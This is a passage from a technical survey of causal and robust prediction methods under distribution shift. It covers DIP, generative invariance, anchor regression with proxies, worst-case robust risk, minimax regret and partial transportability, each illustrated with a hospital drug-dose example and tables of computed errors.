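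Many domain adaptation methods use unlabelled target data to look for features with the same distribution in the source and target. *Domain adaptation under structural causal models* (Chen and Bühlmann, 2020) analyses these methods in linear models where the environments differ in the means of the noise variables. One such method, domain invariant projection (DIP), fits a least-squares predictor under the constraint that its mean prediction is the same in the source and target. The table gives the expected squared error on the target in three of the paper's examples.

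| Example | Least squares on the source | DIP | Best linear predictor for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariates cause Y | 0.20 | 16.33 | 0.20 |
| Covariates are effects of Y | 2.60 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Covariates are effects of Y, and Y also shifts | 0.20 | 4.07 | 0.04 |

DIP does well in the second example because it uses the combination X₁ + X₂ − 2X₃, in which the shifts of the three covariates cancel. In the first example, the shift in the causes lowers the mean outcome by 4, but DIP keeps the mean prediction unchanged, which adds 16 to the error.

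The method therefore relies on the assumption that the mean outcome has not changed. In the hospital that raises all doses by 3, with the mean of X₁ unchanged, DIP must give X₂ zero weight. Its predictor, X₁, has an error of 2 if the drug is useless (c = 0) and 11 if it works (c = 1). The training predictor, X₁ + X₂, has errors of 10 and 1 in the same two cases. Matching helps only if the drug is useless, and the unlabelled data cannot show whether it is.

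Chen and Bühlmann also propose conditional invariant residual matching, a method for cases in which the outcome Y itself shifts. It uses labelled data from several sources to find a combination of covariates whose mean, given Y, is the same in every source. This combination stands in for the missing target outcomes, and the method matches only what remains of the covariates after removing the part related to it. *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* (Du and Xiang, 2022) reports that the theoretical guarantees cover interventions that shift Y, but that the general problem, in which some covariates are causes of Y and others are effects, remained open.

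Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, ask when a single unlabelled image from outside the training support is enough. In their model, two latent parts generate each image. One part determines the label and stays within its training support. The other may take entirely new values but has no effect on the label. Kong and colleagues prove identification under either of two sets of conditions:

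- If the changing part affects only a limited number of pixels, it may move any distance from the training support. A cow remains recognisable even against a background of the moon.
- If it can affect every pixel, as a change of camera angle does, the label-determining part must take finitely many values, the classes must be clearly separable, and the shift must be moderate. A cat seen from behind might pass for another animal.

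The earlier theorem about continuous functions does not apply here, because Kong and colleagues assume that the label cannot depend on anything that leaves the support. In the drug example, the dose shifts, so the corresponding assumption is again c = 0.

### Generative invariance

García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2024), in *Generative Invariance*, make no such assumption about the effects of the covariates. They assume that the covariance between X and the outcome noise ξ is the same vector K in every environment, including the test environment. Their method estimates β* and K from the training data, and the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the test covariates from unlabelled data. It then predicts

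β*ᵀx + Kᵀ Σ⁻¹(x − μ).

If the covariates and the noise are Gaussian, this is the best predictor for that test environment. Its coefficients are given by the minimax formula for linear models, with the actual covariance of the test shift replacing the assumed bound, so the analyst doesn't need to bound the strength of the shift.

However, the training data must identify β* first. The theorem of García Meixide and Ríos Insua requires the mean covariate vectors of the training environments to span the covariate space. In the two-covariate example, the training means all lie along X₁, so the method cannot recover c. With one covariate, a single environment with a non-zero mean is enough, but only because the outcome equation has no intercept. With an intercept, the analyst needs two environments with different means.

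García Meixide and Ríos Insua illustrate this with data from a blood-pressure trial. They trained on two hospitals and predicted kidney function in a third from its patients' blood pressures. Their predictions were much better than those of a regression on the pooled training data, though this result comes from a single choice of three hospitals.

The test covariates cannot confirm that K has stayed the same. In the one-covariate example, with causal slope 1 and Gaussian noise with variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, suppose the test covariate has mean zero and variance 4. Clinicians at one hospital could have produced this by adding a random amount with variance 3 to each dose, which leaves K at 0.8 and makes the best slope 1.2. Clinicians at a second hospital could have produced it by doubling every deviation from the usual dose, which raises K to 1.6 and makes the best slope 1.4. The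 distribution of X is identical in the two hospitals, and generative invariance gives a slope of 1.2 in both. Its expected squared error in the second hospital is 0.52, where 0.36 is attainable.

*Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (García Meixide and Ríos Insua, 2025) develops a Bayesian version that still gives an answer when the training means nearly fail to span the space. As the identifying condition weakens, the prior influences the posterior more. In the two-covariate example, if the prior treats c as independent of everything the data determine, the posterior for c equals its prior, however many unlabelled patients the analyst adds. The width of the prediction interval then reflects what the analyst assumed about the drug.

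### Using an effect of the outcome to detect a change in its causes

*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) allows an intervention on the outcome's own equation, which most of the earlier results exclude. The outcome Y is a class label. The method requires at least one covariate that is an effect of Y and whose equation stays the same in every environment.

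Suppose, in a made-up example, that a blood marker averages 10 among 60-year-olds with a disease and 4 among those without it, in every hospital. In a new hospital, the 60-year-olds have an average of 7.6. If p is the share with the disease, then

7.6 = 10p + 4(1 − p),

so p = 60%. The analyst learns this without a single diagnosis from the new hospital, and it does not matter why the disease is more or less common there. Repeating the calculation at every age gives the probability of disease by age, from which the method predicts each patient's label.

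With L classes there are L − 1 unknown probabilities, so the analyst needs L − 1 such effects, and their class averages must differ enough for the equations to have a unique solution. The variables the analyst conditions on, here only age, must include all other causes of these effects and must not be effects of Y. The supports of the covariates and the label must be the same in all environments. Hidden causes of Y are harmless unless they also influence the marker.

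The calculation depends on the marker's equation being the same in the test hospital. If a new laboratory method there adds 1 to every reading, the true share is 43%, but the calculation still gives 60%. Goddard and Xiang choose covariates by checking whether their relation to Y is stable across the training environments, which is the only check the labelled data allow. Their bound on the test error includes a term for the remaining difference between training and test, and the analyst cannot compute this term without test labels.

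In simulations with two classes, the method averaged about 95% accuracy, compared with about 45% for a standard neural network and about 50% for a method that looks for fully invariant relations. The simulated effects had the same equations in every environment, as the theory requires. Goddard and Xiang also used a tabletop optical device in which sensors respond to a lamp of varying brightness. The classes were three brightness levels, and the neural network version of their method was the most accurate for each of the three choices of test environment.

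### Noisy measurements of the exogenous variable

Anchor regression requires the analyst to observe the exogenous variable Z in training. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, consider the case where the data contain only noisy proxies of Z, such as a postcode-based index in place of a patient's income.

Let Z be one-dimensional with variance 1, and let ρ be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from Z. With Z itself, anchor regression with weight γ protects against interventions that replace Z by any v with E[v²] ≤ γ. With the proxy in its place, the guarantee shrinks to

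E[v²] ≤ 1 + (γ − 1)ρ.

For γ = 6 and ρ = 0.5, the limit is 3.5 instead of 6. An analyst who knew ρ could compensate by choosing a larger γ, but a single proxy does not identify ρ. Oberst and colleagues give a covariance matrix of X, Y and the proxy that is compatible with every ρ from 0.06 to 1. For protection up to E[v²] = 6, the minimax slope is 0.43 when ρ = 1 and 1.18 when ρ = 0.06. Anchor regression on the proxy gives 0.43 in both cases. When ρ = 0.06, this slope has a robust risk of 30.9, although 20.7 is attainable.

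A second proxy solves the problem if its measurement error is independent of the first one's. Let W = Z + e and W′ = Z + e′, and let r be the residual of a predictor. Then

E[rW] E[rW′] / E[WW′] = E[rZ]² / E[Z²],

because the errors e and e′ are unrelated to r, to Z and to each other. The right-hand side is the quantity that anchor regression penalises. The left-hand side contains only observed variables, so the analyst recovers the full guarantee without knowing ρ. With several exogenous variables, each proxy must be a vector that registers every direction in which Z varies. If the two errors have a common source, E[WW′] is too large and the protection is again smaller than intended.

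However, even two perfect proxies for a variable that moved only X₁ in training leave c undetermined.

Proxies and anchors also help when the analyst knows something about Z in the test environment. Targeted anchor regression, also by Oberst and colleagues, takes the mean and covariance of Z after the shift and minimises the expected squared error under that shift. In the anchor regression example where an intervention sets Z to 1.8, ordinary least squares had an error of 4.66 and anchor regression 4.28. An analyst who knows the value 1.8 in advance can use the predictor 2X − 1.8, which has an error of 3.00. If the shift does not happen and Z stays at 1 or −1, this predictor has an error of 7.24, compared with 3.67 for least squares.

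Oberst and colleagues tested these methods on hourly air pollution data from five Chinese cities. They trained on three seasons and predicted the fourth, with temperature as the proxy, for 20 combinations of city and season. In 11 of them, cross-validation chose no penalty, so anchor regression was the same as least squares. In the other nine, the mean squared error was 0.537 for least squares, 0.531 for anchor regression and 0.525 for the targeted version, which used the mean and variance of temperature in the test season. The targeted version beat least squares in eight of the nine, but its error was only about 2% lower on average.

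### Choosing a new training environment

An analyst who can run an experiment before the test environment arrives can choose which direction to add to the training shift span S. A labelled environment that raises the mean of X₂ identifies c, even if the mean of X₁ changes too. If the means of X₁ and X₂ rise by 5 and 2, the mean outcome rises by 5 + 2c, and the analyst already knows that X₁ contributes the 5. If the test hospitals will shift the covariates only along one known direction, a single new environment with a mean shift in that direction is enough, however many covariates there are.

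When the analyst cannot cover every direction, the most uncertain effect is not always the best one to study. Suppose that the effects of X₂ and X₃ are both unidentified, that the noise in each is independent with variance 1, and that there is money for one experiment. If an effect can lie up to L on either side of a central value, and the second moment of the test shift in that covariate is at most m, the best predictor has a worst-case regret from that covariate of

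m²L² / (m + 1).

| Covariate | Range of the effect | Bound on the test shift, m | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ | 0 to 1 | 9 | 2.0 |
| X₃ | −3 to 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The range of possible effects is six times as wide for X₃ as for X₂, but an experiment on X₂ removes more regret because X₂ will shift much more in the test hospitals. The calculation depends on the assumed ranges. If the effect of X₃ could be any number, the regret from X₃ would be unlimited, and the analyst would have to study X₃ first.

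Tripling the shift in the mean of X₂ reduces the standard error of c as much as recruiting nine times as many patients. García Meixide and Ríos Insua derive the large-sample covariance matrix of their estimator and use it to choose which environments to combine when there are more training environments than covariates. When the two numbers are equal, the method needs every environment.

The experiment must also affect Y only through the covariates. If a dosing trial raises the mean dose by 3, and closer monitoring of its patients raises Y by 1, the estimate of c is too high by 1/3. Recruiting more patients does not reduce this error.

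## Choosing a predictor when several models remain possible

An analyst who can't run another experiment still has to give the new hospital a predictor. In the two-covariate example, the training data fix the coefficient of X₁ at 1 but leave the drug's effect c undetermined. Suppose a pharmacologist is confident that c lies between −1 and 1. The analyst can then work out each candidate predictor's worst performance over that range and choose the predictor whose worst performance is least bad.

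The predictor X₁ + bX₂ misses the outcome by

(c − b)A₂ + (1 − b)η₂ + ν.

If the second moment of the test shift A₂ is at most g, the robust risk for a given c is g(c − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1. It is largest at whichever end of the range lies further from b, so the worst case over all the models is

g(1 + |b|)² + (1 − b)² + 1.

With g = 9, the best choice is b = 0, which ignores the dose and has a worst case of 11. Least squares and anchor regression both use b = 1, which has a worst case of 37.

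### The worst-case robust risk

Kostin and colleagues call this quantity the worst-case robust risk. For a predictor with coefficients b, it is

sup over θ in Θ_eq of R(b; θ),

where Θ_eq is the set of models that fit the training distributions. The robust risk R(b; θ) is already a maximum over test shifts, so the definition takes a second maximum over models. If the training data identify the robust risk, all models in Θ_eq agree on it and the second maximum changes nothing. (Partial transportability, a related approach, computes worst cases from a causal graph.)

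No algorithm that uses only the training distributions can guarantee an error below the smallest worst-case robust risk that any predictor attains, because such an algorithm must return the same predictor whichever model in Θ_eq is true. The predictor that attains this minimum depends only on Θ_eq and the assumed bound on the shift. Unlimited training data therefore determine it, even when they do not determine the minimax predictor of the true model.

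The criterion can rank predictors only if β* is bounded. If c can be any number, the term g(c − b)² has no upper limit for any b, even when g is 0.001, so every predictor has an infinite worst-case robust risk. Kostin and colleagues therefore assume that the length of β* is at most a known number C. In the example, β* = (1, c), so C = √2 gives |c| ≤ 1, the pharmacologist's range.

### Deriving the formula

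Write β* = β^S + α, where β^S is the part of β* in the training shift span S, which the training data determine, and α is the undetermined part orthogonal to S. By Pythagoras, the bound on β* limits the length of α to

C_ker = √(C² − ‖β^S‖²).

We can split the bound on the test shift in the same way, as M = M_seen + gRRᵀ, where the range of M_seen lies in S. The columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the unseen directions in which the test environment may shift, and g limits the second moment of the shift in each of these directions.

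As in the section on linear models, the robust risk under the model with a given α is

E₀[(Y − bᵀX)²] + (β^S + α − b)ᵀM(β^S + α − b),

where E₀ is the expectation in the unshifted training environment. The first term is the same for every α because all the models fit the training data. Since M_seen α = 0 and Rᵀβ^S = 0, the second term equals

(β^S − b)ᵀM_seen(β^S − b) + g‖Rᵀα − Rᵀb‖².

Only the last part depends on α. It is largest when α has length C_ker, lies in the span of R and points in the opposite direction to the predictor's own weights there. This gives the theorem of Kostin and colleagues. The worst-case robust risk is

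E₀[(Y − bᵀX)²] + (β^S − b)ᵀM_seen(β^S − b) + g(C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖)².

In slides by Kostin and colleagues, the three terms are the reference risk, the invariance term and the non-identifiability term. The reference risk is the ordinary prediction error without a shift. The invariance term penalises coefficients that differ from the causal ones in directions where the training data reveal the causal effect. The non-identifiability term penalises any use of the unseen directions, and expanding it shows how:

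gC_ker² + 2gC_ker‖Rᵀb‖ + g‖Rᵀb‖².

The first part does not depend on b. The middle part grows in proportion to the length of the weights, not its square, so it still has an effect when the weights are tiny and can set all the weights on the unseen directions to exactly zero. The last part is the ridge regression penalty, which shrinks coefficients but seldom makes them exactly zero.

### When the best predictor ignores the unseen directions

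In the example with c between −1 and 1, the best b is (1 − g)/(1 + g) when g is below 1, and 0 when g is 1 or more.

| Bound g on the unseen shift | Best b | Worst-case robust risk of the best b | Of b = 0 | Of b = 1 (least squares, anchor regression) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.36 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 37 |

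For small shifts, it is better to use the dose as a sign of severity, almost as least squares does. For larger shifts, the dose is too weak a sign of severity to justify the risk of misjudging the drug's effect. Kostin and colleagues describe the predictor with zero weights as abstaining in the unseen directions. It still makes a prediction for every patient, but that prediction does not change with X₂.

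Once abstaining (b = 0) is optimal, the worst-case robust risk is g + 2. It still grows linearly with the second moment of the shift, because the drug may affect the patients even though the predictor ignores it. No other predictor avoids this growth. For any b, the average of (1 − b)² and (−1 − b)² is 1 + b², so the shift adds at least g to the error under at least one of the models with c = 1 and c = −1. The same argument with α and −α gives a minimum growth rate of C_ker² in general.

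By contrast, as shifts inside S grow, the smallest attainable risk levels off because the analyst can use the causal coefficients in those directions.

Kostin and colleagues also give a general threshold for g, above which the best predictor abstains:

(κ + 1)‖RRᵀΣ_ηξ‖ / C_ker.

Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_η, and Σ_ηξ is the covariance of η with the outcome noise in the model with α = 0. In the example, κ = 1, C_ker = 1 and Σ_ηξ = (0, 1), so the formula gives a threshold of 2. The exact threshold is 1, so the formula's threshold is sufficient but larger than necessary.

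With correlated covariates, the formula can also give a threshold that is too low. Suppose that η₁ and η₂ have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and that the outcome noise in the model with α = 0 has covariance 1 with η₁ and 0 with η₂. If C_ker = 1 and X₁ does not shift at test time, the formula gives a threshold of 0. But the predictor that minimises the worst-case robust risk gives X₂ some weight until g reaches 0.5, because X₂ helps to separate η₁ from the rest of the information in the covariates. Instead of using the formula, an analyst can minimise the worst-case robust risk numerically, which is easy because the risk is convex in b.

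### What unseen shifts do to anchor regression and least squares

Anchor regression protects against shifts bounded by γM_anchor, where M_anchor is the average of μ_eμ_eᵀ over the training environments. Kostin and colleagues ask what happens to its predictor when the test shift also has an unseen part, so that the bound becomes γM_anchor + gRRᵀ. Its coefficients are

β^S + (Σ_η + γM_anchor)⁻¹Σ_ηξ,

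and least squares on the pooled training data gives the same expression with γ = 1. For either predictor, the worst-case robust risk is g(C_ker + ‖Rᵀb‖)² plus an amount that does not depend on g. The optimal predictor's risk grows at the rate C_ker² once g is large enough. In the example, the rates are 4 for anchor regression and least squares and 1 for the optimal predictor.

Anchor regression is optimal in the limit as the unseen shift goes to zero. It is also optimal for large unseen shifts if its coefficients happen to have no component in the unseen directions. Otherwise, it does worse than necessary for every γ.

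The relative loss depends on C_ker. If c could lie anywhere between −10 and 10, the rates would be 121 for b = 1 and 100 for b = 0. When the analyst knows very little about the unseen effect, all predictors have a large worst-case error, so the choice between them matters less in relative terms.

Stronger protection against seen shifts can even increase the damage from unseen ones. Suppose that, in the earlier case with noise correlation 0.5, the outcome noise has covariance 1 with both η₁ and η₂, and the training shifts in X₁ have an average second moment of 1. Least squares then gives X₂ a weight of 0.86, and the weight in anchor regression rises towards 1 as γ grows. A large γ prevents the predictor from using X₁ as a sign of confounding, so it relies more on X₂. With a correlation of −0.5, the weight falls from 1.43 towards 1.

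Newer methods can have the same limitation. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) proposes an estimator that uses two training environments to minimise the worst-case risk over a set of test distributions. Increasing its robustness parameter adds stronger shifts to this set, but only in directions in which the two environments differ.

### Estimating the predictor, and a simulation

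To apply the formula to a finite sample, Kostin and colleagues estimate S from the differences in means and covariances between environments. They then run anchor regression or DRIG with a very large γ and project the coefficients onto S to estimate β^S. The analyst supplies both C and the bound on the shift, as well as R, the unseen directions in which the test environment may shift. An analyst who has no information about those directions can let R cover everything orthogonal to S. Minimising the sum of the three terms gives the predictor, and the minimum is an estimate of the best guarantee available.

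The estimated predictor provably converges to the true minimiser as the samples grow, provided that the estimates of S, β^S and the shift bound converge. For β^S, convergence relies partly on a conjecture in the anchor regression literature that the estimates for very large γ converge to the causal coefficients on S.

Their simulation used the setting with 15 covariates and six random mean shifts. To make the test hard, they chose the unseen part of β* to point opposite to the confounding term in the least-squares coefficients. In the two-covariate example, this corresponds to a negative c, because least squares has b = 1. They compared least squares, anchor regression with the correct γ, and the worst-case robust predictor with the correct g.

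When the test environment shifted only in seen directions, the errors of anchor regression and the worst-case robust predictor levelled off as the shifts grew, while the error of least squares increased linearly. Kostin and colleagues then fixed the seen shifts at γ = 40 and added shifts in two unseen directions, with g between 0 and 2. The errors of all three methods now increased linearly. Those of anchor regression and least squares rose much more steeply, while the error of the worst-case robust predictor stayed close to the theoretical lower bound. In the conference version's plots, the error axis runs from about 0.5 to 1.25 for seen shifts alone, and up to 15 when unseen shifts are present.

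The simulation used a deliberately unfavourable true model and supplied g to the new method, so it confirms the formula and shows that the analyst can estimate the predictor from samples, but it does not measure how often real systems are this unfavourable.

### Gene-expression data

The second experiment by Kostin and colleagues used measurements of 622 genes in 162,751 single cells. Biologists had suppressed one gene in some cells and left 10,691 unperturbed. Kostin and colleagues kept the 28 genes that were active in all unperturbed cells and used each in turn as the outcome Y. The covariates were the three genes most strongly correlated with Y.

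Each of the 28 prediction problems had three training sets, each containing the unperturbed cells and 20 cells in which one of the three covariate genes was suppressed. In the test data, 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of the cells came from interventions on the other two covariates, and the rest came from the same intervention as in training. This gives 336 combinations of training and test data. The strength of the shift also varied, because the test cells were restricted to those closest to the unperturbed mean of the suppressed gene, from the nearest 10% to the nearest 90%.

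The comparison covered least squares, anchor regression, DRIG, the worst-case robust predictor, and invariant causal prediction, which looks for covariates whose relation to the outcome is the same in all training environments. The plotted mean squared errors lie roughly between 0.1 and 0.5.

| Test cells from interventions not seen in training | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Anchor regression and DRIG are best |
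| 33%, 67% or 100% | The worst-case robust predictor is best, and anchor regression and DRIG do worse than least squares |

The worst-case robust predictor's advantage over anchor regression and DRIG grew with the share of unseen interventions. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the shifts became stronger, while the errors of the earlier invariance methods rose considerably. These rankings match the theory's predictions for seen and unseen directions, although gene expression may not follow a linear model with additive shifts.

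The experiment supports only limited conclusions, partly because Kostin and colleagues set γ = 50 (for anchor regression, DRIG and their own method) and C_ker = 1 by hand. If the bound of 50 applies in every direction, the formula gives the unseen directions zero weight unless the confounding there is very strong, so the experiment mainly tests abstaining. The methods compared also did not include a natural baseline such as ridge regression or least squares on only the covariate that shifted in training. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain comes from the worst-case formula and how much a simpler way of shrinking the coefficients would have achieved.

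The variation in strength also departs from the theory, because choosing test cells by their level of the suppressed gene selects on the noise η as well as the shift A, and the model requires the two to be independent. The results are averages over 28 genes and three training sets, so they describe typical performance under a few real interventions and can be good even if the method fails badly for one gene.

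### Minimising the worst regret instead

Minimising the largest regret is a reasonable alternative to minimising the worst-case robust risk. A predictor's regret under a model is its robust risk minus the lowest robust risk possible under that model. In the example, the minimax b for a given c is (gc + 1)/(g + 1), and the regret of any other b is (g + 1) times its squared distance from that value. With g = 9, the minimax values run from −0.8 to 1, so their midpoint, b = 0.1, minimises the largest regret.

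| Predictor | Risk if c = −1 | Risk if c = 0 | Risk if c = 1 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 11 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| b = 0.1 | 12.7 | 1.9 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| b = 1 | 37 | 10 | 1 | 32.4 |
| Lowest attainable for each c | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1 | 0 |

The two criteria give nearly the same predictor here, and neither gives least squares. They differ more for moderate shifts. With g = 0.5, minimising the worst risk gives b = 0.33 and minimising the worst regret gives b = 0.67.

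In the general linear model, the regret criterion leads to ridge-type shrinkage in the unseen directions, and the risk criterion adds the term 2gC_ker‖Rᵀb‖, which can set the weights to zero. For every α that fits the training data, −α fits too, and the minimax predictors of these two models lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the minimax predictor for α = 0. The predictor for α = 0 therefore minimises the largest regret. It also minimises the worst-case formula without 2gC_ker‖Rᵀb‖, the middle term of the expanded penalty. Averaging the robust risk over a mean-zero prior for α, instead of taking the worst case, gives the same predictor as the regret criterion.

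*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) argues for using regret because raw risks are hard to compare when some distributions are noisier than others. For example, suppose a predictor with parameter b has an expected squared error of 10 + b² at one hospital and 1 + (1 − b)² at another. The error is larger at the first hospital for every b between 0 and 1, so minimising the worst risk gives b = 0 and ignores the second hospital. Minimising the worst regret gives b = 0.5, which leaves the error at each hospital 0.25 above its minimum.

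That paper subtracts the smallest attainable risk separately for each test distribution. The regret in the table instead subtracts the smallest robust risk for each model, since the analyst is comparing models. In the two-covariate example, both versions give b = 0.1 because the largest regrets occur at the largest shift.

*Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* (2024) separates both of these from ex post regret, which compares a decision with one made after seeing the actual outcome. Someone who already knew each patient's outcome would predict it exactly, so the ex post regret of a prediction is its squared error, and averaging this over patients gives the risk.

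The right criterion depends on how the hospital will use the predictions. If an error above some size harms patients, for instance because clinicians set a dose from the predicted blood pressure, the worst risk is the relevant measure. The harm to the patient is the same even if a better-informed analyst would also have made a large error. Regret is more suitable when part of the error is unavoidable under some models and the hospital wants to limit the avoidable part. Regret also measures how much an experiment could improve the predictions, as in the previous section.

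Both criteria sacrifice some accuracy if the shift they guard against does not happen. With no shift, the expected squared error is 2 for b = 0, 1.81 for b = 0.1 and 1 for b = 1. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) makes the same point about methods that protect against every distribution within a fixed distance of the training distribution. These methods can lose substantial accuracy when the actual shift is far from the worst one in the set.

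### The bound that the training data do not supply

The guarantee depends heavily on C. The next table keeps g = 9 and varies the largest possible size of c.

| Largest possible size of c | b with the smallest worst risk | Its worst risk | b with the smallest worst regret | Its worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.09 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.25 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 11 | 0.1 | 8.1 |
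| 3 | 0 | 83 | 0.1 | 73 |

The choice of predictor is much less sensitive to C than the guarantee is. For shifts this large, an analyst who assumes a limit of 1 when the true effect is 3 still chooses b = 0, but expects a robust risk of at most 11 when the true value is 83. The regret criterion gives b = 0.1 for any limit, as long as the range is symmetric around zero. For smaller shifts, C also affects the predictor. With g = 0.5, the b that minimises the worst risk falls from 0.67 when c is known to be almost zero to 0 when c may be as large as 2.

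Training data can show that C is too small, because β* is at least as long as β^S. In the example, they rule out any C below 1. They cannot show that C is large enough, so the bound has to come from another source, such as pharmacology or trials of similar drugs.

A bound on the length of β* is also a crude way to express such knowledge, because it depends on the units. If the dose is measured in milligrams instead of grams, its coefficient is a thousand times smaller, so the same C allows an effect a thousand times larger. Standardising the covariates removes this dependence, but the bound still treats all unseen effects as equally uncertain and does not favour positive effects over negative ones.

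More specific knowledge can improve the guarantee considerably. Suppose the pharmacologist knows that the drug does not lower the outcome, so c lies between 0 and 1. With g = 9, setting b = 0.5 then minimises the worst risk, which falls from 11 to 3.5. The regret criterion gives b = 0.55, with a worst regret of 2.0. The best predictor now gives the dose a substantial weight because zero is at the end of c's range instead of its centre.

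The analyst can also use the smallest worst-case risk to check whether any predictor is good enough. Suppose the hospital can tolerate an expected squared error of at most 5. When g = 9, no predictor meets this standard for every c between −1 and 1. The analyst would have to show that c lies between about −0.58 and 0.58, or persuade the hospital to limit its change in dosing. Kostin and colleagues suggest using the most adverse model that fits the data to choose the next intervention.

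### The causal function as a fallback

The causal function seems to let an analyst avoid assumptions about the size of the shift. Its risk is the same under every intervention on X, so an analyst who uses it needs neither g nor M_seen. Two results of Christiansen and colleagues from the first section show what an analyst can lose or gain by using a different predictor.

A predictor can match the causal function f in the worst case only if its mean squared distance D from f is at most 4Var(ξ). Its expected squared error is at least (√D − √Var(ξ))², which exceeds the causal function's error, Var(ξ), once D exceeds 4Var(ξ). For example, suppose the drug is useless (c = 0). The outcome noise ξ is then η₂ + ν, which has variance 2, so D can be at most 8. With g = 9, the least-squares predictor X₁ + X₂ is at distance 10 from the causal function X₁, so it cannot match the causal function in the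 worst case. Its robust risk is 10, compared with 2 for the causal function.

The other is that a minimax predictor is never worse than f if the analyst has overestimated the shifts. It is chosen from a class of predictors that includes f, so its worst-case risk over the larger set of shifts is no higher than f's, and f has the same risk on any smaller set. This guarantee no longer holds if the analyst has underestimated the shifts, as the one-covariate example showed.

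These results favour the causal function when the analyst is unsure about the shifts, but the analyst can use it only if the training data identify it. Here the data are consistent with X₁ + cX₂ for every c. Each of these functions has a constant risk only under the model in which it is the causal function. If the analyst picks c = 1 and the true value is −1, the robust risk is 4g + 1, which is 37 for g = 9. The true causal function would have a risk of 5.

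Part of the fallback survives. The training data identify β^S, the causal coefficients in the seen directions with zeros in the unseen ones. By the formula of Kostin and colleagues, its worst-case robust risk is

gC_ker² + E₀[(Y − β^SᵀX)²],

however large the seen shifts are. No predictor can have a worst-case robust risk below gC_ker², so β^S exceeds the optimum by at most its own error in the unshifted environment, which the analyst can estimate. Computing β^S requires neither C nor any bound on the shift.

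In the example, β^S is the predictor X₁, with b = 0. It has the smallest worst-case robust risk for every g ≥ 1 when c lies between −1 and 1, but it can still do much worse than the causal function under some models. If the drug works, with c = 1, and the test hospital varies its dose with g = 9, X₁ has a risk of 11, while the true causal function X₁ + X₂ has a risk of 1.

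## Bounds from causal graphs, for classifiers and for agents

In linear models, the worst-case robust risk is finite only if the analyst can bound the causal coefficients. Sometimes the analyst instead knows which variables affect which others and which parts of the system may differ in the new hospital. For instance, a physician may know that a disease produces a symptom the same way everywhere but that prescribing habits vary. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) uses such knowledge to bound a classifier's error rate without assuming linear equations.

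### Selection diagrams

A causal diagram has an arrow from one variable to another if the first appears in the second's equation, and a two-headed arrow between variables that share an unobserved cause. A variable's mechanism is its equation together with the distribution of its noise. A selection diagram is a causal diagram that also marks every variable whose mechanism may differ between a source domain, which supplies training data, and the target domain. Marked mechanisms may change in any way that respects the arrows, while the rest are the same in both domains.

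Partial transportability means finding an upper bound on the target error that holds in every model that reproduces the source distributions and agrees with the diagram. Jalaldoust and colleagues look for the smallest such bound. As in the linear case, this is the maximum target error over all models that fit the training data, but the diagram replaces the assumed bounds on the shift and β*. The maximum is always finite because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

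The two-covariate example shows what a diagram can add to the data. The dose X₂ is marked because the test hospitals may change it. If there is no arrow from X₂ to Y, the drug has no effect, so c = 0. If there is an arrow but no shared hidden cause, c must be 1. If there is both an arrow and a shared hidden cause, c remains undetermined.

### Three classifiers with different guarantees

In the paper's main example, all variables are 0 or 1. There are ten observed causes and a hidden variable H, which is 1 with probability 20%. The label Y is 1 if an odd number of the causes are 1, but H = 1 reverses this. Two further covariates, W and Z, carry information about H and Y:

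- W is a noisy copy of H. It differs from H with probability 1% in the first source, 2% in the second and 50% in the target.
- Z is a copy of Y with probability 90% and a copy of W otherwise, in every domain.

The diagram marks the ten causes and W. The following error rates come from the equations of the example. (The paper's own table differs from them by up to two percentage points.)

| Classifier | Source 1 | Source 2 | Target | Worst target the diagram allows |
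|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and W | 1% | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 4.5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The first classifier is wrong exactly when W differs from H. It has the lowest error in both sources, but W could be the opposite of H in a target domain, and the classifier would then always be wrong. The second classifier is wrong only when H = 1, which has the same probability in every domain. The third is wrong only when Z copies W and W differs from Y, so its error cannot exceed 10%.

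The best guarantee therefore comes from an effect of Y rather than from its causes. It is hard to tell from the source data that W is less reliable than Z, because the two classifiers that use them do well in both sources. The distinction comes from the diagram, which rules out a change in how Z arises but allows any change in W.

### Searching for the worst target domain

Hidden causes can be arbitrarily complicated, but a finite description is enough when all observed variables have finitely many values. Suppose a binary X affects a binary Y. Each patient then belongs to one of four types: Y is always 0, always 1, equal to X, or the opposite of X. Combining these types with the two values of X gives eight groups, and a model is a list of their probabilities. In an example with two source domains, Jalaldoust and colleagues show that these probabilities must satisfy linear equations for the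 model to fit the source data and keep unmarked mechanisms fixed. The target error is also linear in the probabilities, so linear programming can find its maximum.

This quickly becomes impractical, because with ten binary causes, Y has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible response types. Jalaldoust and colleagues therefore represent each mechanism by a neural network and use the same network in every domain that shares the mechanism. Their algorithm, Neural-TR, adjusts the networks to fit the source data while maximizing the classifier's target error. Where the diagram implies that part of the target distribution equals part of a source distribution, the algorithm estimates that part directly and leaves it out of the search.

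A second algorithm, Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), uses this search to find a classifier with the smallest worst-case error:

1. Start with any classifier.
2. Use Neural-TR to find a possible target domain in which the classifier does as badly as possible.
3. Draw data from this domain and add them to a collection.
4. Choose a new classifier that minimises the largest error over the collection.
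5. Repeat from step 2 until the newly found domain is no longer appreciably worse than those in the collection.

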